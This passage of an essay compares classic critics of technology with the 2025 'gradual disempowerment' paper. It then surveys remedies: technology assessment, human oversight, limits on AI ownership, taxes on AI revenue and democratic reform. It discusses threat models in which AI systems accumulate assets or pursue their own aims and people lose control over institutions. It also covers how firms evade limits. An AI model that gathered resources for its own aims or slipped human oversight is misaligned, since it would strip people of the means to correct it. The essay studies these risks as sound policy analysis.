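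Ellul's defenders can also point to his life. He helped Jewish families and members of the Resistance find safety during the war, sat briefly on Bordeaux's city council, worked with young offenders for years and campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism. He left the council convinced that politicians are powerless against bureaucracy, but he thought the work with young offenders had succeeded. People can act without expecting to win, though, so his activism doesn't settle what outcome he expected.

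The best evidence is Ellul's own recollection in *Perspectives on Our Age* (1981), which Elwell quotes. Before 1968, Ellul had thought people were so trapped in the technological system that they had no further resources to draw on. The student revolts of that year showed him that they were not truly conditioned. Elwell rightly presents this as a broadening of Ellul's views, but Ellul was also admitting that he had earlier seen no way out. *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, so the critics who found no hope in it had read it much as Ellul later remembered it.

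Ellul later took a different position. In *The Technological System*, published in English in 1980, he writes that technology is the determining factor in society but not the only one, and that nobody can seriously maintain that society and the system have become the same thing. In later essays he called for an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they are capable of doing, in public as well as in private life. The New Atlantis observes that he left it unclear how this ethic would take hold. He also wanted movements to stay small and local, because a large one needs a bureaucracy and a publicity department, and so becomes another piece of technique.

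Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023) reproduces a passage from *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988) in which Ellul calls the struggle for an anarchist society essential but the society itself impossible. People can have reason to work toward a goal they cannot fully reach, as doctors do when they treat patients who will all eventually die. Ellul's position is therefore fatalistic only if nothing short of an anarchist society is worth having.

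Elwell admires Ellul but thinks he underrated social movements throughout his work. The campaigns against slavery and for civil rights forced large changes on technological societies, and by 1968 the first was long finished and the second well under way. If Elwell is right, the early Ellul was wrong about which actions were available. He could still be a fatalist despite that error, and his 1954 book comes very close to fatalism.

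### Winner

Near the end of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner includes Ellul's appeal to the defiant individual in a short list of remedies that other writers have proposed. He writes that all of these remedies offer something but seem trivial beside what they would have to overcome, and he is nearly as critical of his own suggestions.

His diagnosis leaves more room for action than Ellul's. Winner argues that technical systems govern people's lives much as laws do, and that society is adopting this new constitution piece by piece with hardly any debate. He blames sleepwalking, and explicitly prefers that word to determinism. It is as if the delegates to the American constitutional convention of 1787 had slept through it. People accepted the disruption that technology caused, he writes, because nobody had asked whether there were other possibilities. (Górski and Jarosławski, in *We fertilize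 machines like bees to flowers*, read that line back to him 45 years later and asked whether it still held.)

To address the problem that nobody is deciding, Winner suggests that the people who will live with a technology should help plan and build it. He also wants designers to make systems that non-experts can understand and that are easy to change, and to prefer those that make people less dependent. He admits that these proposals have "overtones of utopianism and unreality". Existing technologies already take up the available space and money, and there is no body of knowledge about how to build differently. He had also seen the 1960s counterculture try to drop out of the system but mainly change how its members dressed.

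He therefore proposes a way to learn more, which he calls epistemological Luddism. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines. By Winner's account, they rejected any machine that did not improve both the product and the work. He would have a group of people agree in advance to give up a technology for a time, such as the car, television or telephone, rather than destroy it. They would study the discomforts and cravings that follow as evidence of how the device had affected their habits and relationships, then decide whether to take it back and on what terms. People who want to reform a school or a factory could similarly disconnect one of the systems it depends on and study the resulting confusion. The easiest experiment is to stop repairing systems that are already failing.

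Winner describes these ideas as "not so much a call to action" as a reply to logical problems that came up during his investigation. He is more modest in a later interview, quoted by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, where he recommends "tiny, modest steps". Nordmann remarks that the coronavirus pandemic was a large experiment of this kind that nobody had agreed to. Winner doesn't explain who would bear the losses from switching a system off. A firm that did so while its rivals carried on would face the competitive pressure Marx described. Winner was mostly a critic, but he had the beginnings of a programme, and he ends the book by writing that there is a prospect of liberation if people can still dismantle, learn and start again.

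### The 2025 paper under the same test

Kulveit and colleagues emphasise in their executive summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Critics would have seized on this admission if Ellul had made it. But Kulveit and colleagues also write in their conclusion that they believe it is currently possible to intervene.

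The two statements are compatible, because people can often do something useful about a problem that nobody knows how to solve, as doctors did for tuberculosis before antibiotics. But the second statement is weaker than it sounds, since an intervention can fail. A few lines later Kulveit and colleagues write, with more confidence than anything in the paper supports, that "we can navigate this risk" by anticipating it, moderating AI's influence and strengthening people's own.

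Much of their analysis gives reasons to doubt their own remedies. They expect rules that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because such rules sacrifice value, and the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. Giving citizens more direct power over the state could leave the state more exposed to a culture that AI has already shaped. Ellul similarly examined the available remedies and concluded that the system would absorb each of them.

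The 2025 paper still differs from Ellul's early position on who should act and with what instruments. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments and researchers can make a difference, and they treat the failure of a remedy as a reason to look for a better one. Ellul doubted that scientists or other technical experts would free anyone from the system, because they see every problem as technical and so offer solutions that adapt people further to it. He would probably have said the same about much of the paper's research programme.

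They also disagree about time. Kulveit and colleagues warn that losing influence could damage the means by which societies correct their mistakes, and leave people unable to recover. On their view, fatalism is false now but could become true. Ellul moved the other way, from thinking people were trapped to thinking they were not. If the warning is right, it is a better reason for acting early than anything in Ellul. But Kulveit and colleagues would also need to explain when it becomes too late to act, which they don't do in the paper.

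The older theorists and the AI researchers differ little in how hopeful they are. Like Ellul after 1968, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) thought action was worthwhile but could not describe a course of action that would probably work. The older theorist closest to them is Winner, who also offered some principles, doubted them in print and asked for more research.

The table applies the five-part test to all six positions.

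| | What to do | Who acts | Instrument | How soon | Hope of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx | Shorten the working day, then end private ownership of industry | Organised workers | Factory laws, then revolution | Laws at once, the rest undated | High |
| Weber | Put officials under political control | Parliament and elected leaders | Inquiries and constitutional reform | During Germany's reconstruction | Fair for control, none for abolishing bureaucracy |
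| Polanyi | Take labour, land and money out of the market | Governments and unions | Protective legislation | Before change outruns people's ability to adapt | Fair, with serious side effects |
| Ellul | Decline to use all the power available | Individuals and small groups | Restraint and local action | No deadline | Almost none before 1968, some after |
| Winner | Open technical design to the public and disconnect systems to learn from them | Citizens and users | Design rules and temporary experiments | Before systems become fixed | Uncertain |
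| Kulveit and colleagues | Measure and limit AI's influence, and strengthen people's own | Researchers and governments | Research, regulation and new institutions | Before people lose the means to correct course | Uncertain, with no plan |

Premise 2 is false of Marx, Weber and Polanyi, who each named an actor and an instrument and had reasons to expect some success. It is half true of Winner, whose book is mainly, but not only, critique. It fits Ellul's 1954 book fairly well and his later work badly. Being willing to act doesn't distinguish AI researchers from these writers, because nearly all of them were willing too. To claim a different conclusion from the older theories, a researcher would have to show that the new instruments are better than a factory law or a parliamentary inquiry, or that the deadline is real.

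## What science and technology studies recommends

Any new proposal about AI should be compared with work in science and technology studies, as well as with factory laws and parliamentary inquiries. Since the 1970s, researchers in the field have developed methods for influencing technologies while people are still designing them. Much of the field arose in opposition to technological determinism, so its members had good reason to look for points where people could intervene.

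In 1984, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave the field one of its standard examples, the development of the bicycle. Athletic young men in the 1870s liked high-wheeled bicycles partly because they were dangerous to ride. Other people, including many women who wanted to ride, considered them unsafe, and makers tried many designs before settling on the modern one. Pinch and Bijker concluded that a design that looks inevitable afterwards may owe its success to which groups had a say. If they are right, bringing in different groups could produce a different design. But one example can't show how often that works, and it may be a poor guide to technologies that governments think their survival depends on, since few thought that about bicycles.

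### Collingridge and technologies that people can correct

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty that many later methods try to solve. As Croy reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and can change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive because other technologies have come to depend on this one.

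Collingridge uses the car as an example. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have predicted its effects on air quality or social life. Those effects are now clear, but whole cities depend on cars. Paying more attention in 1908 might not have helped much. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people put it into products, use it widely and build their economic life around it.

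Collingridge advised people to make decisions that they could correct. He thought that better forecasting, which most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on, would fail. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. For example, a benefits office that moved its clerks' work to software could keep some clerks in practice, so that it could go back if the software failed. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw attention to remedies of his that later writers neglect. He also wanted people to keep several options in development, make experts less dogmatic, and choose technologies that still perform well when someone makes an error. A system of many small units is easier to change than one made of a few large units with specialised infrastructure.

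AI safety researchers also use "corrigible", usually for an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Collingridge's standard is harder to meet. A trading system may have a working off switch that its owner can't afford to use, because every competitor would keep trading. By his standard, the decision to depend on that system isn't corrigible.

Collingridge admitted that staying flexible costs money, and Croy objects that nobody could work out how much to spend. If it was impossible in 1908 to foresee air pollution from cars, it was also impossible to estimate the cost of monitoring it. The mistakes that flexibility guards against might also turn out to be trivial. Croy thinks Collingridge gave up on prediction too completely, and that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, without insisting on them everywhere.

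AI researchers can help answer this objection. Kulveit and colleagues predict a serious mistake that people would lose the means to reverse. If the prediction is even moderately credible, it justifies giving up a good deal to keep the ability to go back. But the resulting advice, to act while people can still correct course, is much the same as Collingridge's.

Collingridge's ideas have had most practical influence through "responsible innovation", which asks researchers and funders to anticipate effects and consult outsiders early. The European Union made it a theme of Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. British research councils applied it to SPICE, a project on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2011 the team planned to test a balloon and a one-kilometre hose, using only water. An independent panel asked for more work on public views and the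 project's wider implications, so the councils delayed the test. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a conflict of interest over a patent. Responsible innovation can therefore help to stop an experiment, although this one was small and no company's survival depended on it. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma of control but seldom engage deeply with Collingridge's arguments. They also think these writers pay too little attention to who holds power over research and who has to answer for it.

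### Bringing other people into design

Dutch researchers and officials developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s to bring outside views into design early. Assessors find out who is developing a technology, who might use it and who would regulate it. They write scenarios of how these groups might react to one another, then invite the groups to a workshop to discuss the scenarios. They hope developers will change their plans before spending much money. Arie Rip and his colleagues ran these workshops on products such as chips that can analyse a drop of blood, within NanoNed, a Dutch nanotechnology research programme in the 2000s.

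Participants in these workshops can learn a lot about one another's plans. There is much less evidence that they go on to build different products, and the assessors have no power to make them do so. In 2005 Audley Genus and Anne-Marie Coles also criticised the method for giving ordinary citizens too small a role.

Participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help design it, had more openly political origins. In the early 1970s the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members studied the computer systems that employers were introducing and decided what they wanted from these systems. Norwegian unions then negotiated agreements under which workers received information about new systems and elected representatives to deal with them. A 1977 law gave employees a part in designing the systems used to plan and control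 their work.

In the 1980s, Scandinavian researchers and graphic workers' unions tried to design the tools themselves in a project called UTOPIA. They used simple mock-ups, some made of cardboard or plywood, to work out how page-layout software could use typesetters' skills instead of replacing them. The resulting system had a trial at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* but was not a commercial success. The agreements and the law did better than the software, but they also depended on employers needing their workers' cooperation, and fully replacing workers would remove that need.

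Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, review more recent attempts at participation. Wikipedia's ORES project, which uses machine learning to help editors judge edits, let community members report problems, test early models, adjust settings and relabel training data. They resolved many biases and errors this way, but only because the people and procedures around the software supported the work. Companies have a poorer record. One study of the American AI industry found that firms mostly gathered commercially useful opinions, usually late in development, and rarely heard from people whom a system affects but who don't use it. (The AI Power Disparity Index, a proposed measure, would track how unequal such influence over AI is.)

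### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get advice on technology that didn't come from the agencies and companies promoting it. Twelve members of Congress, six from each party, oversaw its work. When a committee asked for a study, the staff assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested groups, reviewed the evidence and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report normally set out options and their likely effects, and left the choice to Congress. The office produced about 750 reports and other studies.

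In 1983 the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment reviewed research on lie detectors and found very little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them for that purpose. The review contributed, but unions and civil-liberties groups had also campaigned against the tests for years. The office's 1987 report on the electronic monitoring of office workers had less effect. It described how employers used computers to count keystrokes and time phone calls, and set out options for legislation, but the bills that members of Congress later introduced never passed.

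Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections and ended the office's funding the following year. Critics said it was slow and duplicated other agencies' work. It had cost about $22 million a year. By then several European parliaments had similar offices, and in 2019 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, expanded its own technology assessments. The American office helped legislators who already wanted to act, but it couldn't make the others act. Monitoring human influence over AI would face the same problem, since a measurement is useful only if someone with power acts on it.

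### Dafoe on determinism and competition

Allan Dafoe's 2015 article *On Technological Determinism* offers one explanation for why these methods have worked best where little was at stake. Dafoe complained that scholars used "technological determinism" mainly as a term of abuse, and he divided it into claims that someone could accept or reject separately. Some are about autonomy, meaning how far technology develops outside anyone's control, and others are about how strongly technology shapes society once it exists. Winner, for instance, thinks that a technology can fix social arrangements for generations, but that people could have chosen a different technology at the start.

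Dafoe argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right because they study different scales. A historian who follows one laboratory for five years will find arguments, accidents and choices, while someone who compares states over several centuries will find that most ended up with similar weapons and factories.

He attributed the large-scale pattern to military and economic competition. States and firms try many arrangements of people and machines, for all sorts of reasons. Those that choose less competitive arrangements tend to lose wars or customers, or copy their rivals, so the competitive arrangements spread whether or not anybody likes them. Japan's rulers, for example, were able to restrict foreign trade and gun-making for more than two centuries while stronger powers stayed away. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed and industrialised within a few decades.

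Dafoe's theory restores part of technological determinism and helps to predict which recommendations will work. A workshop or a union can change a design if the new version is about as competitive as the old one. If it is much less competitive, a national law or an international treaty has to bind the competitors too. Marx drew the same conclusion from the English factories. The theory leaves people more freedom where competition is weak, so it doesn't imply that every useful AI system must spread.

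### What sociotechnical critics recommend about AI

Some researchers accept much of this account of competition but distrust the AI safety field. They call their approach "sociotechnical" because they study people, organisations and machines together. In "Unsafe at Any AUC", Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe however high its AUC ("area under the curve"), a common score for how well a model sorts cases into categories. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which blamed car makers for deaths that the industry had blamed on drivers.

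Their main reason is that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. American hospitals used a model to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers were worried about bias, but the model used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had far lower costs for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed this problem.

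Kroll and colleagues want organisations to give critics real authority. In experiments on team discussions, appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when colleagues knew the dissent was a formality. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode their warnings. A critic therefore needs independence, access to information and protection from retaliation. The organisation also has to agree beforehand which findings will stop a launch. Other measures include records that trace each design decision to the person responsible, and "premortems", in which a team imagines its project has failed and works out why.

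Large technology companies already use something similar to keep websites running. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate, and delay new features once a service has exceeded it. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but the companies deliberately make this difficult and require a written review. Kroll and colleagues think error budgets work mainly because reliability engineers campaigned for them and got executives to commit in advance to putting a long-term reputation for reliability ahead of short-term pressure to release products. They expect a company to need outside pressure, such as regulation, when safety conflicts with its interests.

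They also recommend that researchers test STAMP, a method the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, on AI systems. Analysts start by defining the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls whom, including managers, regulators and machines, and what information each gets back. They search the diagram for conditions that could lead to a loss, and preferably redesign the system so those conditions can't arise. Engineers have used STAMP in several other industries, but it is still unclear whether it will work as well for AI.

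Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, and say that AI safety should concern harms happening now. Their diagnosis is still close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, who also deny that well-behaved AI systems are enough. An analyst could add "citizens can no longer reverse this agency's decisions" to a list of losses and use STAMP to look for ways it might happen. But STAMP relies on the legislatures and regulators at the top of its diagram being willing and able to prevent the loss, and gradual disempowerment is partly a prediction that this will stop being true.

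In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies and that organisations will adopt it slowly. They expect experts to keep disagreeing about catastrophic risk, and they think probability estimates can't settle the matter because forecasters have neither similar past cases nor a precise model to work from. Given this uncertainty, they recommend that policymakers prefer measures that people with different values can accept and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

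Narayanan and Kapoor call their strategy resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They sort its policies into four groups.

| Group | Examples | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Whatever happens with AI |
| Building capacity | Research funding, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Whatever happens with AI |
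| Preparing for specific harms | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Whatever happens with AI |
| Spreading power | Competition, openly released models, several regulators | If AI is a normal technology, though it could make a superintelligent system harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They think it would be hard to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), adds practical examples, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to find security flaws in the systems of hospitals and schools. They also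 concede in it that governments have invested little in resilience. They had seen no concrete federal action in the United States even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing.

People who disagree about whether AI is a normal technology can still support the same policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, because an unusually dangerous technology makes strong defences more important.

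The policies for spreading power are an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the dangers that worry them most, such as inequality and the concentration of power, to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, but think these dangers are unlikely to be existential. More competition between AI companies is a sensible response if the danger is that a few firms will dominate, but it could make matters worse if the danger is that competition pushes people out of the economy. A legislator who accepted the disempowerment argument would therefore have a reason to hesitate over such policies. This practical difference comes from a premise about competition, not from unfamiliarity with the older literature.

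### Comparing AI safety papers with AI ethics papers

AI ethics draws more on science and technology studies than any other part of AI research does. Its researchers mainly study harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination. Comparing its papers with AI safety papers is the closest available way to measure how much the recommendations differ.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. They used all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences between 2018 and July 2025. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers. They compared word frequencies and listed the risks and remedies each field discusses. One author then read the titles and abstracts in random order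 and assigned each paper to up to three categories. The table shows some of the remedies they found.

| Almost only in AI ethics | In both fields | Almost only in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Design with the people affected | Audits and risk assessments | Tracing the internal circuits of models |
| Fairness across overlapping social groups | Learning people's values and preferences | Monitoring a model's written reasoning |
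| Openness about how institutions work | Preventing misuse | Continual learning |

AI safety and AI ethics researchers agree on a good deal, including the need for better governance. But safety researchers who propose monitoring often mean monitoring a model, while ethics researchers are more likely to want transparency from the institution that uses it. People who fear gradual disempowerment need information about the institution at least as much as information about the model. The division of methods between the two fields is only approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning, which removes particular information from a trained model, both as exclusive to safety and as shared by the two fields.

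The researchers also measured how often papers engage with the other field. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the full text of each paper, and the researchers checked 272 of the scores. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning they did not seriously discuss the other field's positions. Only 59 papers discussed those positions and combined the two fields' concerns. About 31% of these 59 papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None dealt with making models robust against attacks, while a fifth of disengaged papers did.

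The broad pattern is probably reliable because it is so lopsided, but the classifications of individual papers are less reliable. At first, the researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they were persuaded, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration between safety and ethics researchers. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The links between the fields depend heavily on a few people and papers. Only 5% of papers account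 for more than 85% of these links, and when the 400 best-connected authors were removed from the data, the share of collaborations within a field rose to 90.7%. But about half of the authors in this network had used keywords from both fields, so many of them know at least some of the other field's vocabulary.

Co-authorship doesn't show whether researchers recommend the same things, since two people who have never met can both call for audits. But Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint about AI ethics, that its calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on. Scholars make much the same complaint about the older social theories. The complaint is often fair, but it doesn't apply to an error budget or to a law that gives workers a say in designing software.

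Differences in training help explain why researchers in one field seldom use methods from the other. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that research with human subjects produces valuable evidence, but technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborate less across disciplines. Participatory design consists largely of work with human subjects, so technical researchers may overlook it for reasons that have little to do with how well it has worked.

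Neither comparison isolates papers on structural risk. Roytburg and Miller left out the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, where Kulveit and colleagues published their shorter paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated AI safety as a single field, excluded work that calls itself sociotechnical AI safety, and did not cover forums such as LessWrong. Their most relevant evidence comes from the 163 papers that weren't disengaged. Of the 38 safety papers that combined the two fields' concerns, 13 discussed public oversight, such as independent standards for audits, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did. About one in seven of the 163 papers discussed races between developers or states. These papers mostly agreed that competition undermines safety precautions, and disagreed mainly about whether anyone could make cooperation credible and enforceable.

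## Proposals for regulation, taxation and democratic reform

Kulveit and colleagues recommend several measures that a legislator could support without knowing how an AI model works. They propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own, progressive taxes on AI revenue, cultural norms against excessive AI autonomy, and stronger democratic processes. They describe each in only a line or two, but others have since developed some of them in more detail.

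### What AI may decide

Mandatory human oversight requires a judge, doctor or benefits officer to approve or refuse what an AI system recommends. The power to refuse is the part most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because a government that needs its officials' approval still depends on some of its citizens.

In 1978, France passed a data-protection law that barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred other bodies from relying on such a profile alone. The European Union adopted a broader rule in 1995 and kept it in its 2016 data-protection regulation.

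These laws protect individuals whom a machine might misjudge. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will collectively lose influence over institutions, which is a reason to keep officials involved even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than they do. That difference could change what the law should allow. The 2016 regulation lets people consent to a fully automated decision, and someone who wants a quick loan has good reason to do so. If the purpose is to keep institutions dependent on people, each such consent weakens the protection for everyone else.

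Human oversight has a poor record, though. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 oversight policies in 2022 and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought that a human reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable.

Norms against excessive autonomy would make people reluctant to hand decisions to AI in the first place. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, proposed a stricter norm in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought people should never give computers some jobs, such as a judge's or a psychotherapist's, however well computers could do them. Kulveit and colleagues oppose only AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough, and they don't specify how much autonomy is too much.

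*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that handing decisions to AI could be good. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so if an AI system shared their aims, insisting on human decisions might be like leaving a ten-year-old in charge. Jan Kulveit replied by asking whose aims the system would share. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up rubber-stamping their decisions. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. His reply suggests that a useful norm would specify who can take a decision back from AI, though it doesn't show that people should keep every decision.

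### What AI may own

An AI system that could own assets could reinvest its earnings and gradually come to own more than people do. Banning AI systems from owning assets would keep the income from capital in human hands, at least legally.

Feudal lords in medieval England had a similar worry about the Church. They collected payments when a landowner died or left a child as heir, but a monastery never died, so they permanently lost these payments on any land it acquired. In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain banned transfers of land to the Church, though the Crown later sold licences for them. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about an owner that never dies, but an AI system could run a business far better than its human competitors, which few people feared monasteries would do.

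*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through human-owned companies called A-corps. It answers the objection that these companies would hasten gradual disempowerment partly by arguing that a human owner would not naturally be inclined to let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own aims. But owners don't always know what is happening in their companies. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that managers controlled many large American companies while thousands of scattered shareholders owned them. Kulveit makes a similar point about Britain's tax office, which still collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Even a fully effective limit on AI ownership could therefore leave people with little control.

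### Taxes on AI revenue

Kulveit and colleagues want to tax AI revenue progressively, give some of the proceeds to people and use the rest to subsidise human work in important sectors. The British economist James Meade set out much of the reasoning in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He asked what would happen if automation made output per worker enormous but nearly all of that output went to a few property owners. To spread property more widely, Meade wanted steep taxes on large inheritances and gifts. He also wanted the state to own some capital and pay everyone a dividend from it.

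The recent work is more specific about what to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour. In their formula, the most that a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital takes 40% of income, the maximum is about 46% of GDP. If capital takes 90%, it is below 10%, whatever tax rate the government chooses. Their working paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommends relying first on taxes on consumption. These may also fall short if AI systems eventually absorb a growing share of resources themselves, and governments might then have to tax what the systems accumulate.

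*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a consumption tax on AI tokens as a remedy for gradual disempowerment, among other harms. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and AI companies often charge by the token. A 10% tax on a $1 bill would raise 10 cents. Only final customers would pay the tax, and the revenue would go to the country where they used the AI, so countries without data centres would get a share.

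Politicians have already begun to propose and approve taxes on AI. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares. They also report that Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Taxation has a practical advantage in the United States because Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while other regulation often needs a supermajority in the Senate.

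*From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises nearly the same programme from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He wants equal taxes on labour and capital, more prestige within professions for technology that creates tasks for workers, more democratic oversight, and more power for workers. His concern is automation that displaces workers without making the economy much more productive, so his proposals don't depend on the premise of full substitution.

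### Faster and stronger democracy

Kulveit and colleagues want democratic processes to become faster, more representative and more robust, so that voters can correct institutions before they drift too far. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl raised the related worry that complicated policy would leave real power with experts. He proposed choosing about a thousand citizens by lot to study one issue for perhaps a year, with expert help, and then announce their conclusions. They could meet by telecommunications.

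Dahl wanted citizens to have more time, while Kulveit and colleagues want the process to be faster. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which also raises the concern that AI is outpacing public deliberation, combines both approaches. It suggests slowing the viral spread of information so that people can check it, and appointing councils that can quickly assess distortions caused by AI. The councils would be faster than Dahl's citizens, but they would also put experts back in charge unless their members were chosen by lot.

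*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that these proposals can work, arguing that democratic states normally fail to restrain private economic power. It quotes Polanyi's remark that American voters were powerless against owners. The remark had some basis, since courts had long used the Constitution to protect property from legislation. But in 1937 the Supreme Court began upholding minimum-wage and collective-bargaining laws. Voters could then restrain owners through their representatives, though these voters were also workers whom their employers needed.

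### Why limits on AI may not last

Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps. Suppose a law requires bank employees to approve every loan, and obeying it costs a bank €2 million a year more than full automation. The bank could instead pay staff to click "approve" without reading the applications. That would cost €1 million a year plus a 10% chance of a €20 million fine, or €3 million on average, so the bank obeys. If AI improves until obeying costs €10 million, the bank will cheat unless the government raises the fine or catches more banks. But by then the government gives up more growth and tax revenue by keeping the rule, and other countries may have dropped the rule.

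Lawyers knew this pattern well before AI. After the Statute of Mortmain, churches arranged for donors to lose sham lawsuits over land, until Parliament closed that loophole in 1285. Donors then gave land to friends who held it for the Church's benefit, and Parliament closed that loophole too in 1391. In a 1933 dissent, the American judge Louis Brandeis described what he called a race of laxity, in which states dropped their caps on the size of corporations as companies obtained their charters from more permissive states.

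Kulveit and colleagues also expect the temptation to keep growing as AI improves. That is plausible under full substitution, but stopgaps can still help, and a limit lasts longer if the government gains from enforcing it. England, for example, kept some form of mortmain law until 1960, partly because the Crown could earn money from the licences.

The argument also gives legislators a reason to prefer taxes to bans, since a company that pays a 10% tax can still keep most of the benefit of using AI. But companies can avoid taxes too. Irwin, Wu and Barez point out that technology companies already do this by moving the ownership of software to affiliates in low-tax countries. Taxing tokens where customers use them would make this less useful, but a company could still under-report its tokens or run a model on its own machines. Irwin, Wu and Barez want cloud-computing providers to audit the token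 counts, and they list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem.

### Moving the problem from the economy to the state

Merrow, a hypothetical country, has two million adults and an economy worth 100 billion crowns a year. Wages account for 60 billion and profits for 40 billion. The government takes 40% of wages and 15% of profits, which gives it 30 billion crowns, 80% of it from wages. The average adult keeps 18,000 crowns of wages after tax.

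AI then doubles the economy to 200 billion crowns, but wages fall to 10 billion. Parliament taxes wages and profits at 40% and collects 80 billion, only 5% of it from wages. It uses half of this to pay every adult 20,000 crowns a year. Including after-tax wages, the average adult now has 23,000 crowns a year and much more free time. Merrow has solved its economic problem, and most people are probably delighted.

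A few years later the government passes an unpopular law. Before AI, a general strike would have stopped production and most tax revenue. Now a strike would barely affect either, and the government could withhold the grant from anyone who took part. But it has to listen to the few companies that supply nearly all its revenue. Merrow's citizens can still vote, but they have few other ways to make the government respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues point out this shift of the burden from one system to another.

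Irwin, Wu and Barez repeat the warning about rentier states and urge governments to pass the token tax while they still need their citizens. But a successful token tax would itself make states depend on AI revenue. Passing it early helps only if the same law also makes it hard for a later government to cut people off from that revenue.

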